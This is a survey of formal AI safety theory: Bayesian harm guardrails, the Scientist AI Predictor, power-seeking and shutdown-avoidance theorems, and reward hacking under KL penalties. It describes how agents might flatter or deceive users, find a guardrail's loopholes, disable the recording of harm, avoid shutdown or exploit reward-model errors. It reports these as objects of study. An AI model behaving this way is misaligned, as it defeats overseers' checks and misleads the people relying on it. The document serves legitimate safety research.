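The researchers also measured how often the stronger bound held. In theory it must hold with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative, and so guarantees nothing, when α is above 0.001. At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theory guarantees. But this good overall figure came from the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. These results come from a game where the truth was on the list and the computer could calculate every posterior exactly.

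### When no theory is true

If the prior excludes the truth and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. This divergence measures how much less probable a theory makes the data, on average, than the truth does. Two theories may be equally close. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner whose only theories are that heads has probability p or 1 − p. With p = 0.6, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The learner keeps switching forever between being almost certain of one false theory and almost certain of the other.

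This breaks the stronger bound. Suppose an action causes harm whenever the coin lands heads. With α at 0.00005, the 60% theory drops off the list once there have been 25 more tails than heads, and the guardrail then estimates the risk at 40%, although the true risk is 50%.

That error is modest, but the closest theory can also be badly wrong about harm. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent has never tried an action that carries a 20% risk of harm. Under theory A, the coin is fair and the action is harmless. Under theory B, the action has the correct risk, but the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The agent observes only coin tosses, which favour A, so after about 500 tosses B typically drops off the list. The guardrail then treats the action as safe and permits it. More tosses further raise the probability assigned to A.

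A weaker guarantee can still hold if the learner has a good enough substitute for the truth. Suppose that, after every history, the truth makes each possible next observation at most 1 + η times as probable as the substitute does, and that the substitute's harm probabilities are within ε of the true ones. Any run of T observations is then at most (1 + η)^T times as probable under the truth as under the substitute. If α is less than δ times the substitute's prior weight, the original proof applies to the substitute, and the true risk exceeds the guardrail's estimate by at most ε, except with probability at most (1 + η)^T · δ. With η = 0.001 and δ = 5%, this bound on the failure probability is about 14% after 1,000 steps and exceeds 100% by 3,000. Theory A fails the condition on harm probabilities, because its estimate for the action that matters is off by 0.2.

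David Freedman showed in 1963 that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, a Bayesian posterior can settle on something false even when the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a countable list of theories and giving the truth itself positive weight.

Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan later proved that Bayesian conclusions can be brittle, in the sense that a tiny change to a model can reverse them. Suppose a theory spreads its probability evenly over ten billion possible readings of an instrument. If someone alters the theory to rule out only the reading that occurs, none of its predicted probabilities changes by more than about 10^−10, but that reading eliminates the altered theory. This is a worst case, because someone has to choose the alteration with the data in mind. The example shows why the probabilities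 given by a substitute for the truth must be close to the true ones in ratio as well as in difference.

### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

An agent's beliefs affect its actions, and its actions determine what it observes. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop with a concept from economics, the Berk–Nash equilibrium. An action is an equilibrium if, when the agent always takes it, the theories that best fit the resulting data make that action look best. These theories only have to fit better than the agent's other theories.

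Suppose users approve of 60% of flattering answers and 80% of honest corrections. The agent has two theories.

| | Approval of flattery | Approval of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 80% |
| Theory A | 60% | 40% |
| Theory B | 30% | 80% |

An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval, which fits A perfectly, and flattery is the best action under A. An agent that always corrects sees 80%, which fits B perfectly, and correction is the best action under B. Both habits are therefore stable. If the flatterer tries corrections in 10% of its answers, A still fits the combined data better than B. B fits better only if the agent corrects users more than about 36% of the time. With other theories, the agent can keep switching between actions forever, because each action produces evidence for a theory under which the other is better.

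For such cases, Xu and colleagues use a theorem by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. The method starts with the set of all possible actions and repeatedly removes those that no belief learned from actions still in the set could justify, until no more can be removed. Under the theorem's conditions, any action the learner keeps returning to is in the final set, so the learner's long-run behaviour is safe if every action in that set is safe.

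This guarantee does not need realizability, but working out which theories fit best requires knowing the real environment, which is possible in a simulation and seldom elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the agent's actions become optimal given its beliefs. Xu and colleagues argue that flattery, fabrication and strategic deception in language models arise in this way, and that deception can persist however large the objective penalty. In behavioural experiments on six model families, they found safe behaviour only within limited ranges of rewards. Even if such results fit the theory, they do not show that a language model holds beliefs of this kind, because other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

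One recommendation is to design an agent's prior so that it cannot represent beliefs that would justify unsafe behaviour. But an excluded belief may be true, and then the designer has made the misspecification worse.

### Estimated posteriors

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it and list the effect of the resulting errors as an open problem.

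If every estimated posterior is within a factor of two of the correct value, halving α is enough to keep the true theory on the list of plausible theories. But an absolute error of 0.0001 is too large in the bandit test, where the true theory's posterior may fall to about 0.00005. Finding the plausible theories is also much harder than estimating their posteriors, because the guardrail has to search for theories that are both rare and alarming.

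The estimator's errors are most dangerous when the agent proposing actions is a strong optimizer, because the agent may seek out the rare actions that the estimator wrongly approves. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find these loopholes, but they have no answer yet.

The agent could also tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. While the recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data cannot favour either. If the agent disables the recording, the second theory starts to predict the data better, even though it is false. However, with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to be on the list until the first failure, so if the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

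### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the problem of approximate posteriors. It concerns Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads. The central part of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, given a fixed set of training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares it to a network of theories that people can query.

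Two rules are meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. First, its training data separate facts from claims. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth accelerates upward, the data include only the fact that the society wrote it, and the Predictor has to work out whether the claim is true. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate program, the scaffold, takes any actions and withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount.

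Critics of an earlier version objected that a predictor will be wrong if it ignores how people act on its answers. The 2026 design lets the Predictor forecast what would happen if the scaffold released a given answer, and the scaffold looks for an answer that stays correct once released. For example, if announcing a probability q of a bank run makes the real probability 0.2 + 0.5q, the scaffold can announce 0.4, because the real probability will then also be 0.4.

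The 2024 paper bounds the true probability of harm. The 2026 theorem instead measures harm by the ideal posterior, the probabilities a perfect Bayesian would reach from the same prior and data. A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail adds more than an allowed amount of risk by that measure. The safety theorem therefore doesn't use realizability. Bengio and colleagues' argument for the Predictor's accuracy still requires a correct causal model among the hypotheses, and they state that the theorem leaves open whether the ideal posterior reflects the relevant hazards. In the example of the coin and the untried action, a Predictor that matched the ideal posterior exactly would predict that the action is harmless and count as safe.

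The argument bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by sorting Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialization, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most C · R at every stage of training. With R at one in a billion, a C of 1,000 gives a bound of one in a million, while a C of ten billion gives a vacuous bound of 10.

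The proof takes only a few lines, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences, and that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot's guardrail must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

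They stress that the theorem does not assume independence and that the figures are illustrative, but the share depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If one blind spot caused all the errors together, the share would be 1%. Neural networks reuse the same internal features for many questions, so errors on similar conversations are unlikely to be independent.

A geometric version of the argument has the same weakness. It treats a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for harm and the arrow points in a random direction, about 1% of its squared length will lie in the harmful dimensions on average, and the chance of 2% or more is below 10^−849. However, training may not spread errors evenly, and Bengio and colleagues note that the estimate can fail if the training loss barely penalizes the harmful errors.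 They propose searching for dangerous Predictors among networks with similar losses. Such a search could refute a claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim.

The theorem holds for an approximate posterior as long as the errors do not combine to cause harm. For individual decisions, Bengio and colleagues add a safety margin. If the Predictor is within 0.02 of the ideal posterior and the limit is 0.05, the scaffold should act only on estimates below 0.03. They assume that, with enough training, large errors become rare among the questions that arise in use, but an agent that searches for the Predictor's mistakes would change which questions arise. They leave adversarial questions to future work, so the loophole problem from 2024 remains open.

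The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, agents built around the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. And a limit on each answer doesn't establish a limit on the whole deployment, as the exploding bandits example showed. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole sequence of answers would be safe if the Predictor matched the ideal posterior.

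LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem does not establish a claim that strong, because it gives the same bound for every level of loss. A cautious guardrail also gives up useful answers.

### Objections to the safety case

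*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the 2024 bound, accepts the proofs but calls the realizability condition circular. To check that some theory on the list describes the world well enough to predict harm, one would already need the kind of assurance that the bound is supposed to provide. The post also claims that the bound has no approximate version when the condition fails. That is true of the theorem as published, but the argument from a substitute theory gives an approximate bound for a limited number of steps. The circularity objection also applies to the substitute, because someone has to show that its harm probabilities are nearly right for actions nobody has tried.

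The 2026 paper does not answer the post directly, but it defends realizability by arguing that ordinary language, mathematics and computer code can together express every known scientific model. This makes it plausible that the true theory has some prior weight, but the 2024 bound also needs that weight to be reasonably large. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, as Solomonoff's does, a theory 1,000 bits long has a weight of 2^−1000, and the 5% guarantee needs an α below about 5 × 10^−303. The guardrail would then have to take into account almost every theory that the data had not flatly contradicted, including some that predict disaster from any action.

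Another objection, which the same post attributes to *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, is that a system cannot learn causes without acting. Bengio and colleagues reply to a similar worry that the scaffold or human researchers can gather information, which can then be added to later training data. This answers the objection when someone can safely run the experiment, but not when the first trial of an action might be a catastrophe.

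*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection and recommends adding partly independent controls. These can help even if realizability fails, as long as they do not fail in the same cases as the Predictor.

### World models that leave things open

The 2024 guardrail belongs to a wider programme called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that year. Bengio and colleagues describe such a system as having a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy meets the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic, and the world model may be a distribution over several theories.

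A verifier's proof is about the world model. If the model omits a way for a valve to fail, the verifier can correctly prove that a plant controller never causes a leak in the model, and the real plant can still leak. The proof carries over to the real plant if the model allows for everything the plant might do, even if it also allows for much that the plant never does. Engineers similarly design a bridge for a maximum load without predicting each lorry that will cross it.

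Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies this idea to learning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns an exact probability to every observation, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. The hypothesis is true if the real environment is in the set.

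Suppose an agent has to predict a string of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, while the others follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include the copying rule and leave the other bits unspecified. An agent that learns the rule gets at least half the bits right, whatever the others are.

An ordinary Bayesian can reject the rule even though it is correct. For example, one theory might include the rule but also predict the other bits with 99% confidence and get about half of them wrong, while a second theory treats every bit as a coin toss. The first theory gives each pair of bits a probability of about 0.1 on average (a geometric mean), while the second gives 0.25. The learner therefore comes to believe the second theory, which doesn't include the rule.

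In the example of the untried action, a hypothesis could combine a fair coin with a risk of harm anywhere between 0 and 30%. The true risk, 20%, is in that range, and no number of coin tosses would count against the hypothesis. A guardrail that used the top of the range would treat the risk as 30%.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it, since at least one of the agent's sets must contain the real environment. Wider sets are more likely to contain it but give weaker guarantees. If a set allows for disaster whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. An agent that learns by exploring also risks irreversible mistakes. Researchers have proved regret bounds for some restricted problems, including certain bandits, but there is no efficient general algorithm that could replace the Bayesian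 learner in a guardrail for open-ended tasks.

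## Policies that are exactly optimal

An exactly optimal policy earns the highest expected reward that its environment allows. Trained agents rarely have such a policy, but a theorist who assumes one can work out what an agent will do from its reward function, without knowing how it was trained. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom had argued informally that agents with very different goals would all try to keep running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence. The best-known result in alignment theory that assumes optimality is a version of this idea, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

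### Permuting the rewards

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes with finitely many states. At each step, the agent's state and action determine the probabilities of its next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 1, the agent's objective depends almost entirely on its average reward in the long run.

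Suppose such an agent has two moves. One leads to outcome A, such as shutdown, where it stays forever. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. If the rewards of the four outcomes are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal agent avoids A with probability 3/4.

The theorem does not require random rewards. Take any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes, and in 18 of these the 10 goes to B, C or D. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such reassignments of a reward function its orbit. Their claim that "most" reward functions favour a move means that in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative.

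The proof compares what the agent can do after each move. Every policy produces a list of how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The second move offers at least as many options as the first if swapping some pairs of states turns every list available after the first move into one available after the second. Here, swapping A and B turns "stay at A forever" into "stay at B forever", which the agent can also do. If a reward function makes A the best outcome, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the second move optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least half of those that favour one move over the other favour the second. The argument also requires that the two moves lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way.

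Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best future reward per step that the agent can get from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and γ is near 1, the power of A is 1/2 and that of the junction is 3/4. But the move that gives more power is not always optimal. In one of their examples, a longer route leads to three outcomes and a more direct one leads to two of them. The longer route gives more power, but the direct one is optimal two times out of three, because it usually leads to the best outcome.

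### Agents that are not optimal

In the example with four outcomes, any rule that treats the outcomes symmetrically reaches each of them equally often, so it takes the second move with probability 3/4. This is true of an agent that always picks the worst outcome, an agent that picks at random, and a satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. For example, with rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 and a threshold of 3, A is good enough in half of the assignments of rewards to outcomes, and the satisficer then picks it half the time, so it reaches A with probability 1/4.

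An agent that instead chooses at random at each step takes each of the two moves with probability 1/2. Its rule is symmetric between moves but not between outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare this distinction to the one between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem replaces optimality with retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. It is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if n permutations each turn any parameter that favours the first set into one that favours the second, and the resulting parameters are distinct. In every orbit, at least n times as many parameters then favour the second set as favour the first. In the example, A can trade places with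 B, C or D, so n is 3, which gives the share of 3/4. They prove that agents are retargetable in this sense if they maximize expected reward, minimize it, satisfice, or choose outcomes with probabilities that rise exponentially with reward.

Small departures from optimality do little harm in this example. An agent that acts optimally with probability 1 − ε at each step, and randomly otherwise, takes the second move with probability 3/4 − ε/4, which is 0.725 when ε = 0.1.

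The agent must be competent enough to reach the other outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from many rooms. They treat a training method as a decision rule whose parameter is the reward function. The 2015 algorithm DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change of rewards could send its agents elsewhere. A method that can explore three more rooms finds a sword as well as the first room's key. If its agent stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents, though they say that applying this to real-world agents is speculative.

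### Whether goals are random

The theorem thus depends less on optimality than on counting every reward function in an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not choose a reward function by shuffling numbers. Suppose designers want an agent to accept shutdown, and training gives it that goal 90% of the time and a random reward function from the orbit the other 10%. In the four-outcome example, the agent then avoids shutdown 7.5% of the time instead of 75%.

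The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and the alternative still leads to B, C or D, the optimal agent enters Dreamland with probability 97%. Thorstad argues that either designers can make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly.

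The second answer also undermines the original argument, since the agent might see little difference between B, C and D. If their rewards are always equal, the agent takes the second move only half the time. A defender could reply that the outcomes open to a running agent differ in ways that usually matter to its goals, while the states of Dreamland differ only in the agent's idle thoughts. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what real goals are like, which the theorem does not establish.

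Turner raised a different objection in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*. The theorem treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but in training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network. A network rewarded for eating pizza may learn to seek pizza rather than the reward itself. A later note limits the essay's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning through a model of the environment. Retargetability partly answers the objection, because it requires only that changing the reward changes what the trained agent brings about. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals.

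Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward. They consider every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in training were optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. They put the agent in a new state, from which it can shut down or carry on but can't return to any state from training. Rewards for unseen states don't affect how well a goal fits the training data, so the permutation argument applies to them.

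In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of these repeatable states gives a goal that makes carrying on optimal. With n repeatable states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90% for nine states. A state counts towards n only if the agent's discounted visits to it total more than 1. For a state that the agent reaches every ten steps, the total is about 0.6 when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 9.6 when γ is 0.99, so the result applies mainly to patient agents.

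Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks it uniformly from the compatible set, and that no reward is negative. The last is needed because an agent that expected only losses would prefer to shut down. The shutdown state must also be new to the agent, which excludes agents that designers have trained to enter it. Picking the goal uniformly means that training reveals nothing about unfamiliar states, although neural networks usually treat such states much like similar ones they have seen. The result drops the assumption that the reward is the goal, but it still relies on counting compatible goals equally.

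The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve them. Gallow also points out that disempowering humans could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

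*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is instrumentally convergent in some sense but doubts how much this predicts, because in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks one option above another. Instrumental convergence is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Thorstad, who had already criticized these theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), stresses the difference between finding something useful and pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help with most of a person's goals, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent may likewise value keeping its options open, but not enough to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues proved a result about options and shutdown, and only conjectured that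 optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The proof makes shutdown avoidance a reasonable worry when designers know little about an agent's goals, but n/(n + 1) is not a forecast for any particular trained system.

### What a competent agent must know

Other theorems start with an imperfect agent and ask what its performance implies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume only that an agent does reasonably well at a wide range of goals. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is δ if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

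√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent a choice between incompatible goals. In a simplified version, the agent must try an action 100 times, and its first move commits it to getting a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. If the result has a probability of 0.3, a good agent switches goals when k reaches about 30. An agent with a small δ can choose wrongly only when the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed, so it switches close to the right k. Even an agent with a large δ can't choose a goal whose chances are far worse, and as the number of tries grows, the range of k where it can err shrinks as a share of that number.

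The table gives the bound for P = 0.5.

| Sub-goals (n) | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The bound of 0.75 is vacuous, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can miss 0.5 by more than 0.5. For any fixed δ below 1, the error goes to zero as n grows, so the guarantee weakens gradually and does not need an optimal agent.

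But real agents usually fail more often at longer tasks. Suppose that each extra sub-goal reduces an agent's chance of success, relative to the best possible, by 1%. Then 1 − δ is 0.99^n for n sub-goals, and the bound is tightest at about 100 sub-goals, where δ is 0.63 and the error is at most 0.12. At 500 sub-goals the bound is 0.39, and at 1,000 it no longer constrains the error. The loss per sub-goal would have to be 0.1% for the tightest bound to be about 0.04.

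Rare events are even harder to estimate. With n = 100 and δ = 0.1, an estimate of a 1% risk may be off by 1.5 percentage points, and so could be zero. Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to check whether an agent's plans are safe, but a model can meet this bound and still omit a rare disaster. They also prove that we can learn nothing this way from an agent that is optimal only for immediate results, since such an agent need not know the probabilities.

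In the experiments, agents learned a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly as 1/√n, as in the theorem. No proof covers this average case, and an optimizer that planned with such a model could still exploit the few transitions the model gets badly wrong.

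The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes its environment and can reach every state from every other. It therefore does not cover irreversible shutdown, which the power-seeking theorems address. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had proved a related result for agents that must cope with changes in their environment. If an agent's regret stays bounded across a large enough set of changes, one can recover an approximate causal model from its policies, and the model becomes exact when the agent is optimal. Coping with these changes takes more knowledge than reaching many goals in one environment. An agent can predict storms from a barometer without knowing whether the barometer causes them, but it needs to know this if someone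 sets the barometer by hand.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

An agent may be hard to predict even if its policy is exactly optimal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system always takes the best action according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. An observer sees those decisions and their results but not the model.

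In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Another drug then brings every patient to that level. Two causal models fit all the training data but predict different outcomes after this change.

| | Recovery with treatment 0 | Recovery with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
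| With the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

The models disagree because the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level. The observer can still find limits by considering the extreme cases. In training, 40% of all patients have that level and recover with treatment 1, and 20% do so with treatment 0. Treatment 1 will therefore help at least 40% of patients, while treatment 0 might help as many as 80%, if all the unobserved patients recovered. At the other extreme, treatment 1 might help every patient and treatment 0 only 20%. The AI's estimate of the advantage of treatment 1 can therefore lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

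If the new situation resembles training more closely, an observer can predict the AI's choice. Suppose 90% of patients already have the level, and 72% of all patients have it and recover with treatment 1, compared with 36% for treatment 0. Treatment 0 can then help at most 46%, so the AI will not choose it. Data from several environments narrow the limits further. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no past behaviour rules out any decision. An observer also cannot tell from behaviour whether an AI considers its decisions fair, if fairness depends on how the same person would have fared as a member of another group.

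Bellot and colleagues also relax their own assumptions. If the AI's predictions in training may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI can distinguish treatments only when their expected benefits differ by more than some λ, the observer can rule out a treatment only when the other is sure to be better by more than λ. The AI may also pursue an internal measure of health that differs from the recorded one. If at least 90% of patients who recover also count as healthy by the internal measure, the lower limit is −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures relate, the limit is −1, the lowest value possible.

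## A reward function with no errors

An agent that maximizes exactly the reward it is given can still do badly if that reward is slightly wrong. How badly it does depends more on how often very large errors occur than on the size of the typical error.

Suppose each option's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is that value plus an independent error from the same distribution. An agent picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. The chosen option's score is about 4.6 on average, but its true value averages only half that, about 2.3, because value and error contribute equally to the score. Choosing by score still helps, since the true value of a randomly chosen option would average 0.

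If the errors follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³ when x is large. This is slower than any exponential decay, so the distribution is called heavy-tailed.

| Errors | Options searched | Score of the pick | True value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 14 | 0.35 |
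| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.035 |

These heavy-tailed errors also have a larger standard deviation, but that accounts for little of the difference. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, the top-scoring option would still have a true value of 1.6 after a search of 1,000 options and 2.4 after a search of a million. Heavy tails matter mainly because they change how an option gets a very high score. With the first kind of error, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, whereas with heavy tails it most likely comes from an ordinary true value and an error of about 10.

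Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose a satisficer raises its threshold for a good enough score without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has sufficiently lighter tails, the expected true value of its pick approaches the average over all options. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

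### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new policy's answers.

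Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the reward has heavy tails. Suppose the reference policy's reward averages 0 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for large t. A new policy matches it 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise gives an answer with a reward above a million, so its average reward is more than 100. Such answers have a probability of 10^−18 under the reference policy, but the new policy gives them so rarely that the divergence is only about 0.003 nats (units of natural logarithm). If true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, a divergence that small can raise the average true value by at most 0.08. By making the extreme answers both rarer and more extreme, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

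The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, because sampling will not turn up an answer with a one-in-10^18 chance of appearing. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow. Bounding the reward also rules out this failure, but it can introduce other errors. For example, if a trading agent's reward caps its losses, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at the cap to one far beyond it.

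If error and true value are light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as developers relax the penalty. This result requires independence, and errors that merely average zero at every level of true value are not enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, true value is standard normal, and the score has normal errors when true value lies between −1 and 1 but is exact otherwise. A score of 6 then almost always comes from a mediocre option with a large error. The expected true value of the selected option stays below 1 however high the score threshold is.

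Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, and rewards for random strings showed no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for strings that score unusually well. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. This is evidence for light tails in those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Yet other researchers had found that optimizing a reward model eventually lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because answers that exploit a reward model's errors also tend to be bad.

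### Proxies that cannot be gamed

One could try to avoid the problem by choosing a proxy that never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, provided the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean.

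If the robot can also act at random, the second proxy fails too. Cleaning the attic for certain is worth 1 under both reward functions. Cleaning the whole house with probability 0.4 is worth 1.2 to the owner but 0.8 under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or is indifferent between all of them. The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a coin at the start and then follow one policy throughout. Suppose the proxy is not indifferent, and the two reward functions never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy A is best under both and some policy B is worst under both. Under each reward function, any third policy C is worth as much as some lottery between A and B. Suppose the lottery must give A with probability 0.3 to match C under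 the true reward, and 0.5 under the proxy. A lottery that gives A with probability 0.4 is then better than C under the true reward and worse under the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. The probabilities must therefore match for every C, so the rankings are identical. The result also holds for the set of policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies.

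Skalse and colleagues published a proof that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. The original result fails when there are only two policies and they have unequal value, because a proxy that isn't indifferent between them must rank them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order.

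Unhackability is a very strict requirement. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the two differ only slightly in value or no training process would ever reach them. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They suggest a definition that ignores differences smaller than some ε, but do not develop it.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent that optimizes a proxy including only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could lower it further to increase the proxy.

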